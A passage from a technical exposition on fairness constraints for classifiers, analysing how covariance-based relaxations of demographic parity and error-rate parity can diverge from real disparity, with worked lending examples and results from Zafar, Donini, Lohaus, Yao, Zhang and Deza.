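They derive it from a general requirement that the average loss on positive examples be similar in both groups. This requirement is equality of opportunity if the loss counts mistakes, and it becomes the constraint above if the loss is linear in the score. They use hinge loss for accuracy, as in ordinary support vector machines, so the whole problem is convex.

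With a linear classifier and c = 0, changing the data can replace the constraint. Suppose that in the lender example, the two groups' repayers differ on average by −0.30 in income and 0.10 in payment history. The lender can replace these two features with one, payment history plus a third of income. Repayers in both groups have the same average on this new feature, so any linear classifier trained on it satisfies the constraint. In general, this step removes one feature and adjusts all the others. It works with any algorithm that produces a linear model, and Donini and colleagues also use it with the Lasso, a method that sets many coefficients to zero.

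They also prove a bound on the error that the relaxation introduces. Let sign(f) be 1 for an approval and −1 for a refusal. For each group, take the difference between the average of sign(f) and the average of f among people with positive labels, ignoring its sign. Half the sum of these two differences is the discrepancy D. The disparity in selection rates among these people is then at most

half the difference in their average scores + D

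If a group has two repayers with scores of 0.5 and 1.5, the average score and the average sign are both 1, so the group adds nothing to D. If their scores are 0.1 and 0.3, the average score is 0.2 but the average sign is still 1, so the group adds 0.4. The relaxation is therefore accurate when scores are close to 1 and −1 on average. Donini and colleagues report that D was on the order of 0.01 on all their datasets. Anyone who can calculate D can also count the approvals and measure the disparity directly, so the bound is mainly useful for explaining when the relaxation works.

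On the Adult data, with sex left out of the features, the gap in selection rates among high earners was 0.09 for a linear support vector machine tuned with fairness in mind and 0.01 for their linear method. Accuracy fell from 78% to 75%. On a dataset about drug use, the gap fell from 0.25 to 0.10 with no change in accuracy. The gap of 0.10 was measured on test data, where neither the constraint nor the bound applies.

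### Error rates and the convex-concave version

Limiting differences in error rates is harder, because the classifier determines who counts as a mistake. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, replace the score in the covariance with

g = min(0, m)

The value of g is zero for every correct decision and negative for every mistake, and it becomes more negative as the mistake gets farther from the decision boundary. A defaulter with a score of 2 has g = −2, while one with a score of −1 has g = 0. Only people with negative labels contribute for false positive rates, and only people with positive labels contribute for false negative rates.

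The function g has a bend at zero, so the covariance is no longer linear in the coefficients. One group's sum is convex and the other's is concave. Zafar and colleagues solve the problem with convex-concave programming, which replaces the part that makes the constraint nonconvex with a linear approximation, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats from the new solution. They say this works well in practice, but it doesn't guarantee the best solution overall.

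The original formula for false positive rates also mistakenly calculated Ā from everyone instead of only from people with negative labels. Zafar and colleagues corrected this in the journal version. In the lending example, group 0 has 40 defaulters and group 1 has 60, out of 100 applicants each. If every wrongly approved defaulter has the same score, the original covariance is zero when the lender approves 12 defaulters in each group, even though the false positive rates are 30% and 20%. The corrected version compares averages per defaulter, so it would detect this difference.

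The 2016 paper tested the method on data about the COMPAS risk-assessment tool, predicting which of 5,278 black and white defendants in Florida would reoffend within two years. Without constraints, logistic regression was 66.8% accurate. Its false positive rate was 35% for black defendants and 17% for white defendants, and its false negative rate was 31% for black defendants and 61% for white defendants. Constraining both error rates reduced the gap in false positive rates from 18 points to 3 and the gap in false negative rates from 30 points to 11, with an accuracy of 66.1%. This classifier used race as a feature. Zafar and colleagues suspect that the remaining gaps were due to the small training set of 2,639 people.

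Constraining one error rate can widen the gap between groups in the other. In one artificial dataset, an unconstrained classifier made both kinds of error more often for group 0. A constraint on false negative rates alone increased the gap in false positive rates from 25 percentage points to 55. When Zafar and colleagues repeated this experiment for the journal version with constraints on both rates, accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. The classifier made error rates similar across groups by classifying nearly everyone as positive, including at least 80% of the people with negative labels in each group.

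### What happened as the threshold fell

Zafar and colleagues began their 2017 experiments on demographic parity with artificial data. They generated 4,000 people with two features each, half labeled positive and half negative, so that the two classes formed overlapping clouds. To assign the protected attribute, they rotated each person's features by a fixed angle and calculated how likely the rotated point was to belong to the positive cloud. Group membership follows the label more closely when the angle is smaller.

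They then trained logistic regression with two successively lower values of c. The journal version gives the results:

| Angle | Constraint | Accuracy | Selection rates, groups 0 and 1 | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | None | 87% | 33%, 74% | 45% |
| 45° | Higher c | 82% | 44%, 62% | 71% |
| 45° | Lower c | 74% | 50%, 51% | 98% |
| 22.5° | None | 87% | 21%, 87% | 24% |
| 22.5° | Higher c | 71% | 38%, 62% | 61% |
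| 22.5° | Lower c | 60% | 47%, 46% | 98% |

Lowering c rotated the decision boundary further from its original position, partly undoing the rotation that had created the disparity. At 22.5°, making selection rates nearly equal reduced accuracy by 27 points, leaving the classifier only 10 points better than a coin toss. Most of the information that predicted the label also predicted the group, and the constraint prevented the classifier from using it.

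The real data were a version of the Adult dataset with 45,222 people and a Portuguese bank's records of 41,188 clients. In the Bank data, the label is whether a client subscribed to a term deposit, and the protected attribute is whether the client is between 25 and 60 years old. Zafar and colleagues randomly split each dataset five times into 70% for training and 30% for testing, and averaged the results.

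Without constraints, logistic regression was 84.6% accurate on Adult and selected 8% of women and 26% of men, a ratio of about 31%. On Bank, it was 91.1% accurate and selected 6% of clients aged 25 to 60 and 25% of the others, a ratio of 24%. As c fell, the ratio rose steadily on both datasets, while training loss rose and accuracy declined. A covariance of about zero corresponded to a ratio of about 100% on the training data.

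Zafar and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as often small. On Bank, it could hardly have been large, because only 11% of clients subscribed. A classifier that predicts that no one subscribes is already 88.7% accurate, and the unconstrained classifier is only 2.4 points more accurate. On Adult, always predicting the more common class gives 75.2% accuracy, which leaves more room for a loss to show.

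On Adult, the constraint moved men into the negative class and women into the positive class. On Bank, it only moved younger and older clients out of the positive class, because this reduced accuracy less. A bank looking for subscribers may not want to achieve fairness by finding fewer of them, which was one reason for testing the reverse problem.

With a cap on total loss, raising γ moved members of the favoured group out of the positive class and members of the other group into it. In a second version, the researchers also required a positive score for every member of the favoured group whom the original classifier had selected. This version added people from both groups to the positive class and was less accurate than the first at the same ratio of selection rates.

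Zafar and colleagues also applied the constraint to race on the Adult dataset, using five categories. Selection rates became nearly equal with a modest loss of accuracy, except for the category "Other", which contains only 353 people, too few for a reliable estimate of the covariance.

None of these experiments gives a formula for choosing c. The covariance is measured in units of the score, so dividing every coefficient by ten also divides the covariance by ten, without changing any decisions. In the experiments on race, the researchers therefore set c as a fraction of the unconstrained classifier's covariance. They acknowledge that the link between covariance and the p% rule is "only empirically observed", and that an exact relationship would depend on the classifier and the dataset. A user who needs a ratio of 80% has to train with several values of c and measure the ratio each time.

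The journal version adds that zero covariance does not imply equal selection rates. Lohaus, Perrot and Von Luxburg (2020) found in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that a model satisfying a relaxed constraint of this sort can be "surprisingly unfair".

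## Where zero covariance leaves a real disparity

Decision boundary covariance compares only the groups' average scores, so a classifier can have zero covariance and still select the groups at very different rates. Another classifier can have equal selection rates and a large covariance, in which case the constraint excludes it even though it is already fair.

### Equal averages, unequal selection rates

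Suppose a lender scores five applicants in each group and approves everyone with a positive score.

| | Scores | Average score | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, −4 | 0 | 80% |
| Group 1 | −1, −1, −1, −1, 4 | 0 | 20% |

The averages are equal, so the covariance is zero and the classifier meets even the strictest limit, c = 0. But the disparity is 60 percentage points, and the ratio of the selection rates is 25%, far below four-fifths. One very low score in group 0 cancels four slightly positive ones, and one very high score in group 1 cancels four slightly negative ones. More data wouldn't help, because if each of these people stood for 10,000 applicants with the same score, the covariance and both selection rates would stay the same.

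### The constraint ignores the intercept

Adding the same number to all ten scores changes who gets a loan but has no effect on the covariance.

| Added to every score | Covariance | Selection rates, groups 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 0%, 0% |
| −2 | 0 | 0%, 20% |
| 0 | 0 | 80%, 20% |
| 2 | 0 | 80%, 100% |
| 5 | 0 | 100%, 100% |

This holds for any data. Write the score as f(x) = g(x) + b, where b is the intercept. The covariance is then

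(1/n) Σ (Aᵢ − Ā) g(Xᵢ) + b × (1/n) Σ (Aᵢ − Ā)

The second sum is zero because the deviations of a set of numbers from their average always cancel, so b drops out. Lohaus and colleagues prove this for both the covariance constraint and the version Donini and colleagues use.

The training loss alone therefore determines the intercept. In logistic regression, this makes the average estimated probability equal the share of positive labels, as it would without a fairness constraint. Because the intercept isn't chosen to equalize the two groups' selection rates, the gap between them is left to chance.

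Lohaus and colleagues demonstrate the problem on 600 artificial data points. They trained a linear classifier under the constraint and then moved its boundary sideways, which changed the disparity but not the relaxed measure. They also mapped both measures over a range of slopes and intercepts. The classifiers with almost no disparity were in different parts of the map from those that counted as fair under the relaxed measure.

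A user could adjust the intercept after training to reduce the disparity, since this can't violate the constraint, but it doesn't always help. In the example with ten applicants, the selection rates are equal only if the intercept is set so that the classifier approves everyone or no one.

### Meeting the limit by shrinking the scores

The covariance is measured in units of the score, so a classifier can meet any limit above zero by shrinking its scores, without making its decisions fairer.

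Zafar and colleagues define the covariance using a person's signed distance from the decision boundary, which doesn't change when all the coefficients shrink by the same factor. For linear classifiers, however, their formula uses the raw score w·x, which is that distance multiplied by the length of w. If the formula used the true distance, shrinking the coefficients would not help satisfy the constraint, but the constraint would become |w·u| ≤ c‖w‖, which is not convex.

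In the earlier example with four people (x = 6 and 7 in group 0, x = 2 and 3 in group 1), the only way to reduce the covariance is to shrink w. Suppose that both members of group 0 repay and both members of group 1 default. The covariance is −w, so w can be at most c. Logistic regression sets w = c and puts the boundary halfway between the groups, which gives f(x) = c × (x − 4.5).

| Limit c | Estimated chance that the person with x = 7 repays | Selection rates, groups 0 and 1 |
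|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 100%, 0% |
| 0.1 | 56% | 100%, 0% |
| 0.01 | 51% | 100%, 0% |
| 0 | 50% | 0%, 0% |

Reducing the limit a hundredfold makes the classifier less confident, but the disparity stays at 100 points. At c = 0 everyone scores zero, so the lender refuses them all.

With several features, training can also change the relative sizes of the coefficients, as it did when the boundary rotated in Zafar and colleagues' artificial data. Shrinking the coefficients increases the training loss, which limits how much shrinking is worthwhile. But the user can't tell from the value of c how much of the reduction in covariance came from shrinking and how much from different decisions.

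### Flexible models and a few extreme scores

A covariance limit of zero removes any benefit from shrinking the scores, but it still allows extreme scores to cancel ordinary ones. Lohaus and colleagues argue that this cancellation occurs when the constraint is combined with a flexible model.

They used 1,000 training and test points from the Adult data and a classifier that scores a person by a weighted sum of their similarities to training examples. The similarity falls off with distance (an RBF kernel), so the decision boundary can bend around small clusters of people. They varied the fairness limit and the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps the model simple to prevent overfitting. The disparity in the test data depended mainly on the regularisation. When it was weak, the fairness limit had no effect, and tightening the limit reduced the disparity only when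 the regularisation was strong enough.

Their explanation is that a flexible model can change the scores of a few people without affecting anyone else. Suppose each group has 100 members, and every score is 1 or −1. The lender approves 60 people in group 0 and 30 in group 1, so the average scores are 0.2 and −0.4. If the model raises the score of one approved person in group 1 who repays from 1 to 61, group 1's average rises to 0.2 and the covariance becomes zero, but every decision stays the same and the disparity is still 30 points. The training loss doesn't increase either, because this person's hinge loss is zero at both scores.

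Regularisation penalises such a change. In the simplest case, where each weight affects only one person's score, raising a weight from 1 to 61 adds 3,720 to the sum of squared weights. Lohaus and colleagues considered regularisation strengths from 0.000001 to 0.01 in their main experiments. At the lowest strength, the change would add 0.004 to the training objective. At the highest, it would add 37, whereas a classifier that gives everyone a score of zero has an average hinge loss of 1. A linear classifier is less able to make such a change at any strength, because a coefficient that raises one person's score also changes the scores of everyone else with that feature.

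The main experiments trained on 10,000 people from the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute and a fairness limit of zero. These are averages over ten runs, measured on test data:

| Model | Difference in average scores | Disparity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible, no constraint | 0.52 | 0.21 | 18% |
| Flexible, covariance constraint | 0.02 | 0.20 | 18% |
| Linear, no constraint | 0.86 | 0.25 | 19% |
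| Linear, covariance constraint | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24% |

In the flexible model, the constraint removed almost all of the difference in average scores but only one point of disparity. The linear model reached parity, but its error matched that of a classifier that predicts a low income for everyone.

Lohaus and colleagues had chosen the regularisation strength and kernel width for accuracy. When they chose them for fairness instead, the constrained models became about as fair as the best alternatives on most datasets. That may satisfy a practitioner, but Lohaus and colleagues point out that it is then unclear whether the fairness comes from the relaxation or from the choice of settings.

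### The surrogate-fairness gap

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, give the mismatch a name and a formula. The surrogate-fairness gap is the real disparity minus the value that the surrogate assigns to it. When the surrogate is the score itself, as in the covariance constraint, the gap is

disparity − (average score in group 1 − average score in group 0)

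where the disparity is group 1's selection rate minus group 0's. One can also calculate it person by person. Each person contributes 1{f > 0} − f, and the gap is the average contribution in group 1 minus the average in group 0.

In the example with ten applicants, the four approved members of group 0 each have a score of 1 and contribute nothing, while the rejected member has a score of −4 and contributes 4, so the group's average is 0.8. In group 1, four people contribute 1 each and the one with a score of 4 contributes −3, so the average is 0.2. The gap is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is the whole disparity. The gap equals the disparity whenever the covariance is zero. The constraint controls the difference in average scores but does not limit the gap, which can take whatever value best reduces the training loss.

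People far from the boundary matter most, because the size of their contributions has no limit. The approved repayer with a score of 61 contributes −60. Yao and colleagues call such cases large-margin points. They trained logistic regression on three datasets, with and without a zero-covariance constraint, and drew boxplots of the scores in the test data. Most people were close to the boundary, but 7.61% of people in the Adult data, 5.12% in COMPAS and 0.82% in Bank were outliers in the plots. Almost all the outliers had positive predictions. These percentages measure how common extreme scores are, not how much of the gap they cause.

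Yao and colleagues also argue that extreme scores make the constraint unstable, meaning that its value can change a lot from one sample to another. If a surrogate always lies between 0 and 1, the difference between the groups' averages lies between −1 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 1. The variance has no such limit when the constraint uses the raw score. The limit of 1 is a weak guarantee, though, because it holds for any quantity between −1 and 1. Yao and colleagues cite more direct evidence from an experiment by Bendekgey and Sudderth, in which adding a single extreme point to artificial data moved the decision boundary a long way.

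Their own measurements are less clear-cut. They trained linear classifiers with a penalty on the difference in average scores and measured the disparity on test data. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Dataset | Large-margin points | Disparity without penalty | Disparity with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 7.61% | 0.182 ± 0.018 | 0.060 ± 0.020 |
| COMPAS | 5.12% | 0.281 ± 0.035 | 0.039 ± 0.022 |
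| Bank | 0.82% | 0.192 ± 0.003 | 0.037 ± 0.041 |

The penalty removed at least two-thirds of the disparity on every dataset, so the relaxation is useful for simple models. Some of the remaining disparity may be due to the penalty's limited size, which allows some difference in average scores.

On Bank, the standard deviation rose from 0.003 to 0.041, which is larger than the average disparity. Large-margin points are unlikely to explain all of this, because Bank has the fewest of them. One of its two age groups is also small, with only 1,978 members, about 495 of them in the test data. Chance differences between samples could account for a standard deviation of up to about 0.023, according to a formula that Yao and colleagues derive. The sigmoid, a bounded surrogate, had a standard deviation of 0.044 on the same data.

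### Fair classifiers that the constraint rejects

So far the constraint has accepted classifiers that it should reject. It can also make the opposite mistake, as with these eight applicants:

| | Scores | Average score | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 1, 1, −3, −3 | −1 | 50% |
| Group 1 | 3, 3, −1, −1 | 1 | 50% |

The selection rates are equal, so demographic parity holds exactly, but the covariance is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. This contradicts the remark in Zafar and colleagues' 2017 paper that a classifier with equal selection rates will have approximately zero covariance if the training set is large enough. Any number of copies of these eight people would still have a covariance of 0.5. The remark would be true if the whole distribution of scores were the same in both groups, as the *Fair Regression* version of demographic parity requires. Equal selection rates require only that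 the same share of each group has scores above zero.

Requiring zero covariance can greatly reduce accuracy. Suppose the numbers in the table are also the applicants' only feature x, and everyone with a positive x repays. The classifier f(x) = x makes no mistakes and satisfies parity. But for any linear score f(x) = wx + b, the covariance is 0.5w, so a limit of zero on the covariance forces w to be zero. Everyone then gets the same decision, which is wrong for half of them. Any limit above zero would allow a small positive w, and therefore a classifier that makes no mistakes.

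Lohaus and colleagues found both errors in the same experiment. The data came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and the task was to predict from 38 descriptions of each photograph whether the person was smiling. Sex was the protected attribute. All three of these models used the flexible kernel:

| Method | Difference in average scores | Disparity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.46 | 0.20 | 15% |
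| Covariance constraint | 0.02 | 0.17 | 15% |
| SearchFair | 0.38 | 0.01 | 17% |

SearchFair, their own method, adjusts a penalty until the real disparity is close to zero. Its classifier has almost no disparity and only two points more error, but a strict limit on covariance would rule it out because its average scores differ between groups by 0.38. The same limit accepts a classifier with a disparity of 17 points. A flexible model could probably make SearchFair's decisions with equal average scores, but the constraint does not favor those decisions over less fair ones during training.

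### Solutions close to zero

If a penalty replaces the limit, the best solution to the relaxed problem can be at or near w = 0, where the classifier ignores the features. In the example with eight applicants, let the objective be the average logistic loss plus λ times the size of the covariance. At w = 0, a small increase in w reduces the loss at a rate of 1, because the average size of x is 2 and the slope of the logistic loss there is one-half, but it raises the penalty at a rate of 0.5λ. If λ is 2 or more, increasing w never lowers the objective, and the best solution gives everyone a score of zero. A penalty on the real disparity would be zero for any positive w with b = 0.

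Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk (2024), in *Fair and Accurate Regression*, show the same effect on 200 artificial data points with two features, generated by the procedure of Zafar and colleagues. They plotted the objective of logistic regression with a fairness penalty as the first coefficient varied and the second stayed at zero, once using the real disparity and once using its relaxation, the difference in average scores. The relaxed objective was lowest when the first coefficient was close to zero, which makes the model trivially fair but uninformative. A convex approximation by Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), which uses hinge functions, had the same problem. A tighter relaxation by Deza and colleagues followed the real objective more closely and gave a better balance of fairness and accuracy at every penalty they tried.

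The plot probably makes the linear relaxation look worse than it is. With the second coefficient fixed at zero, the only way to reduce the difference in average scores is to shrink the first. If both coefficients can vary, every pair with w·u = 0 has no penalty, and some of those pairs may predict well. The classifiers that Zafar and colleagues trained to near-parity on data of this type lost a lot of accuracy, but they still used the features.

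Deza and colleagues also found an advantage in the cruder relaxations. Models trained to satisfy the real constraint, exactly or through a close approximation, tended to give many people scores close to zero. A slight change in such a person's features can reverse the decision, so a classifier that looks fair on training data may have a disparity on new data. The linear relaxation is less prone to this because it accounts for how far each score is from zero.

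This is consistent with the finding that the relaxed solution is close to zero, because shrinking all the coefficients together doesn't move anyone closer to the boundary relative to other people, so it makes no decision easier to reverse. The fragile classifiers are those with many people close to the boundary and just enough of them on each side to satisfy the constraint.

### Why the gap is known only after training

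Donini and colleagues bound the disparity by half the difference in average scores plus the discrepancy D. For demographic parity, D is the sum over the two groups of half the distance between the group's average of sign(f) and its average score.

For the ten applicants, the average of sign(f) is 0.6 in group 0 and −0.6 in group 1, and both average scores are zero. D is therefore 0.6, exactly the disparity. After adding 2 to every score, D is 1.2 and the disparity is only 0.2. The bound is still correct but useless, since no disparity can be more than 1. For the eight applicants, D is 1 even though the selection rates are equal. A small D is enough to make the relaxation reliable, but a classifier can be fair even when D is large.

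Requiring a small D during training would bring back sign(f), which counts decisions, and the relaxation was used to avoid those counts. Lohaus and colleagues point out that the condition is not convex, and Donini and colleagues check it only after training the classifier.

The bound would be useful in advance if every classifier in a family had a small D, because any of them that met the relaxed constraint would then be fair. Lohaus and colleagues say it isn't clear that such a family exists. Ordinary linear classifiers are not one. If a linear classifier approves 80% of each group, the average of sign(f) is 0.6 in both. Multiplying its coefficients and intercept by ever smaller positive numbers leaves its decisions unchanged but brings the average scores closer to zero, so D approaches 0.6.

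## Relaxations that track the real disparity more closely

Average scores are a poor guide to disparity, so researchers have looked for better methods that are still practical for training. Some replace the linear function in the covariance constraint with a curve closer to the step function that turns scores into yes-or-no decisions. Others train with a crude surrogate, but measure the disparity in actual decisions and use that measurement to correct the training.

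### A convex upper bound and a concave lower bound

A hinge-shaped curve doesn't work directly in the fairness constraint because one of the two selection rates has a minus sign. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2019), in *Fairness-aware Classification*, remove the minus sign by counting refusals in group 0 instead of approvals. (This is the hinge-based approximation by Wu, Zhang and Wu mentioned earlier, and has no connection with the multi-class method of another Zhang.)

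disparity = group 1's selection rate + group 0's refusal rate − 1

Both rates can now take a convex curve without cancelling its convexity. The method uses a different curve for each direction of the constraint. The curve max(0, 1 + f) is convex and never below the indicator, so it gives an upper bound on the disparity:

upper = average of max(0, 1 + f) in group 1 + average of max(0, 1 − f) in group 0 − 1

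The curve min(1, f) is concave and never above the indicator, so it gives a lower bound:

lower = average of min(1, f) in group 1 + average of min(1, −f) in group 0 − 1

Requiring the upper bound to be at most d and the lower bound to be at least −d gives a convex constraint. Any classifier that satisfies it has a real disparity of at most d in either direction.

There may be no such classifier. Take the eight applicants from the previous section, with scores of 1, 1, −3 and −3 in group 0 and 3, 3, −1 and −1 in group 1. Their disparity is zero, but the upper bound is 3 and the lower bound is −1. Dividing every score by 3 brings the bounds to 1.67 and −0.33, which are still 2 apart. No classifier can bring them closer, because max(0, 1 + f) is at least 1 + f and min(1, f) is at most f, so each of the two groups adds at least 1 to the gap. If the upper bound must be at most d and the lower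 bound at least −d, the bounds can be at most 2d apart, so no classifier satisfies both limits when d is below 1.

Because the bounds are loose, Zhang and colleagues adjust the limits to compensate. Let R be the largest disparity that any classifier could have with the available features. A classifier reaches it by approving exactly those people whose features make them more likely than average to belong to group 1. For hinge curves, their theorem shows that a classifier's disparity exceeds the lowest possible disparity by no more than its upper bound exceeds the lowest possible upper bound. Those two minimums are −R and 1 − 2R, so one can subtract 1 − R from the upper bound and, by the same argument, add 1 − R to the lower bound.

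This isn't enough, because the adjusted bounds are still at least 2R apart, and the disparity can only range from −R to R. With hinge curves, a constraint that guarantees limits of d and −d is therefore feasible only if d is at least R, and in that case every classifier already satisfies those limits. Zhang and colleagues give d ≥ R as a test for when training needs no fairness constraint. They calculate that R is 0.967 on the Adult data.

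Lohaus and colleagues encountered this problem on their artificial data. When the two limits were equal, no classifier satisfied the constraints at any value up to 1.13, although a disparity can't be more than 1. When the limit in one direction was zero, no classifier satisfied them even with the other limit at 1.95. The final formula for the lower limit also has a misprint. It adds a term that the theorem implies should be subtracted, which makes the limit much too loose on data like Adult.

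In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues varied the two limits to get different levels of disparity. Used this way, the limits are tuning settings and don't guarantee anything by themselves, but the hinge curves can still steer training towards parity if the program checks the real disparity separately.

### SearchFair

SearchFair, the method of Lohaus and colleagues, does this check. It trains a classifier by minimising

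training loss + λ × fairness term + β × penalty on large weights

and then counts decisions to find the real disparity. If the classifier trained with λ = 0 favours group 1, the fairness term is the upper bound above. If it favours group 0, the term is minus the lower bound. There is no absolute value around the term, so raising λ keeps pushing in the same direction even after the selection rates are equal. A large enough λ therefore usually reverses the disparity.

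The program finds the point in between by bisection. Suppose the disparity is +0.20 at λ = 0 and −0.30 at λ = 1. The program tries λ = 0.5 and finds a disparity of −0.12, so it searches between 0 and 0.5. At λ = 0.25 the disparity is +0.05, so it searches between 0.25 and 0.5, and so on. Lohaus and colleagues halve the interval ten times, which narrows λ to within 0.001 and takes about twelve training runs, including the two endpoints. The program returns the classifier at whichever of the last two endpoints has a disparity closer to zero.

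Bisection can fail if the disparity jumps over zero. The main theorem gives conditions under which the disparity in the whole population is a continuous function of λ:

1. The training objective is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction. A penalty on squared weights ensures this.
2. The fairness term stays between −B and B for some number B.
3. There is a measure of distance between the classifiers that training can produce.
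4. Classifiers that are close together by this measure give each person similar scores.
5. For each of these classifiers, the share of people in either group with a score of exactly zero is negligible.
6. The features in each group have a probability density that meets a mild technical condition.

Strong convexity ensures that each λ has a single best classifier. Together with the bound on the fairness term, it also ensures that this classifier, and so each person's score, changes gradually as λ changes. Because hardly anyone has a score of exactly zero, a small change in scores can reverse only a few decisions, so the selection rates also change gradually. If the disparity is positive at one λ and negative at another, it must therefore be zero somewhere between them.

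This works with any convex fairness term that meets the conditions and can produce disparities of both signs, even if the term approximates the disparity poorly. That is a much weaker requirement than for the covariance constraint, whose surrogate has to be correct at the solution.

Continuity also explains why SearchFair can return a single classifier while the reductions approach needs a mixture. In the game with classifiers U and V, the best response switched from one to the other at λ = 0.2, and neither satisfied parity. With a strongly convex surrogate objective, the solution instead moves gradually from favouring one group to favouring the other, and passes through parity.

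The condition on zero scores fails when many people have identical features. If half of group 1 shares the same features, their scores all cross zero at the same λ, and the group's selection rate jumps by 50 percentage points. Even without such clusters, the program estimates disparity from a sample, so parity on the training data is still subject to the usual sampling error.

More fundamentally, the theorem doesn't guarantee accuracy. Several values of λ may give zero disparity, and bisection returns whichever it finds. Lohaus and colleagues prove separately that a fair and accurate classifier exists if the measure of similarity between people meets certain conditions. Roughly, people must be more similar on average to others with the same label, by a clear margin, and about the same share of each group must meet this margin. This result doesn't guarantee that SearchFair will find that classifier.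 Bisection is also suited to a single disparity, so equalized odds or several groups would require a search over several multipliers at once.

### Surrogates for the model, real counts for the multipliers

Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan proposed a game in 2019 that can handle many constraints. They call its objective the proxy-Lagrangian. The two players have different objectives:

the model player minimises training loss + Σ λₖ × surrogate violation of constraint k

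the λ-player maximises Σ λₖ × real violation of constraint k

The model player needs gradients, so it uses the surrogate. The λ-player needs only the amount by which the current model violates each constraint, so it can measure the violations directly by counting the model's decisions.

This corrects both of the covariance constraint's errors, at least in simple cases. For the eight applicants, the average scores differ by 2 but the selection rates are equal. There is no violation, so the λ-player leaves the multipliers at zero, and training can keep a classifier that a strict covariance limit would reject. For the ten applicants with equal average scores and selection rates of 80% and 20%, the violation is large, so the λ-player keeps raising the multiplier. This pushes group 0's average score below group 1's and keeps pushing until the decisions change.

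Unlike in the reductions game, one player's gain here isn't always the other's loss, because the two players measure violations differently. Averaging their moves therefore may not lead to a saddle point, and the convergence proof needs a stronger form of regret for the λ-player. The result is again a randomised classifier with small real violations, but its accuracy is guaranteed only relative to models that satisfy the surrogate constraints. If the surrogate rules out the best fair classifier, the guarantee doesn't cover the accuracy lost.

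The two games are more alike in practice. When the reductions approach uses logistic regression, it sets the multipliers from real counts and trains the classifier on a surrogate loss, just as the proxy game does. The main difference is that the reductions approach first adds up each person's penalties for error and unfairness, then applies one surrogate loss to the total, while the proxy game applies separate surrogates to the error and to each constraint.

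Consider a repayer in group 0 whose approval carries a fairness cost of 0.2. The reductions approach gives this person a weight of 0.8, so the loss is 0.8 × log(1 + e^(−f)). A proxy game with a linear surrogate could instead use log(1 + e^(−f)) + 0.1f. At a score of zero, both losses push the score up at a rate of 0.4. At a score of 4, the first loss pushes it up slightly, but the second pushes it down at a rate of 0.08, because the linear penalty has the same slope even when the score is far from the decision threshold.

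The proxy game also suits neural networks better, because the model player can take one small gradient step per round instead of training a new classifier.

### Bounded surrogates

A linear surrogate lets one extreme score cancel many ordinary ones. The sigmoid, σ(f) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)), prevents this because its value always lies between 0 and 1. Bendekgey and Sudderth proposed it as a fairness surrogate in 2021. Yao and colleagues generalise it to σ(wf), where a larger w makes the curve steeper and closer to the yes-or-no step.

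For the ten applicants, this is the difference between the groups' averages, taken as group 1 minus group 0:

| Surrogate | Difference between groups |
|---|---|
| Score itself | 0.00 |
| Sigmoid, w = 1 | −0.18 |
| Sigmoid, w = 2 | −0.41 |
| Sigmoid, w = 5 | −0.59 |
| Actual decisions | −0.60 |

One can bound the remaining error. Suppose every score is far enough from zero for σ(w|f|) to be at least 1 − γ. The sigmoid then differs from each person's decision by at most γ, and each group's average is off by at most γ too. If the surrogate disparity is at most ε, the real disparity is at most

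ε + 2γ

Yao and colleagues state a bound half this size, which can't be right. If the sigmoid is almost a perfect step and the selection rates are 60% and 40%, the real and relaxed disparities are both 0.20, but their formula would limit the real one to about 0.10.

People close to the boundary are now the main source of error, because the sigmoid is about 0.5 for them while their actual decision is 0 or 1. In a group of 1,000, a hundred such people could change the estimated selection rate by up to 5 points. Shrinking a model's scores can also still make it look fairer. In the earlier example with four people, the classifier f(x) = 0.1 × (x − 4.5) approves everyone in group 0 and no one in group 1. Its disparity is 100 points, but the estimate from the ordinary sigmoid is only 10.

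Raising w to 20 corrects the estimate to 95 points, but makes training harder. The slope of σ(wf) at a score of 1 is about 0.20 when w = 1, 0.03 when w = 5, and less than a ten-millionth when w = 20. For most people the curve is now almost as flat as the step it replaced, so its slope gives little information about how to reduce the disparity. Yao and colleagues therefore recommend a moderate w and accept a looser bound, because some people will be too close to the boundary.

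The sigmoid also isn't convex, because it curves upward below zero and downward above it. Training may therefore stop at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. This matters less for neural networks, whose training problem isn't convex anyway.

Yao and colleagues propose another fix, the balanced surrogate, which works with any of these curves. It multiplies one group's surrogate by a factor chosen so that the surrogate disparity equals the real one for the current classifier. Suppose group 0 has an average score of 0.2 and a selection rate of 60%, and group 1 has an average score of −0.4 and a selection rate of 30%. Group 1's average minus group 0's is −0.6, but multiplying group 1's scores by 0.25 changes the difference to −0.3, the real disparity. The program then retrains the classifier, recalculates the factor and repeats until the factor settles, smoothing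 the changes to prevent oscillation.

The correction is exact only for the classifier that produced it, and sometimes no usable factor exists. In this example, a factor applied to group 0 would have to be −0.5. The method doesn't allow negative factors, so it returns to the original surrogate. Yao and colleagues found that balancing made unbounded surrogates fairer but sometimes made bounded ones slightly less fair.

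### A tighter convex relaxation

Deza and colleagues keep the problem convex by relaxing fairness and accuracy together. Their starting point is an exact formulation in which each person has a variable z, equal to 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. Two inequalities link z to the score, using a large number M:

−M × (1 − z) ≤ f ≤ M × z

Because z must be 0 or 1, this is a mixed-integer problem. It can be relaxed by letting z take any value between 0 and 1, but then the program can set z = 1/2 for everyone. Both groups then appear to have a selection rate of 50%, and if M is large, the scores can be the same as without a fairness constraint. Deza and colleagues prove that no convex constraint on the scores and the z's alone can do better when the scores are unbounded.

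Their solution is to make fractional decisions cost something. A person with a fractional z counts partly as a yes, with a score s₁ that can't be negative, and partly as a no, with a score s₀ that can't be positive. The two must average to the person's actual score, and the person's loss is the average of the two losses:

f = z × s₁ + (1 − z) × s₀

loss = z × loss(s₁) + (1 − z) × loss(s₀)

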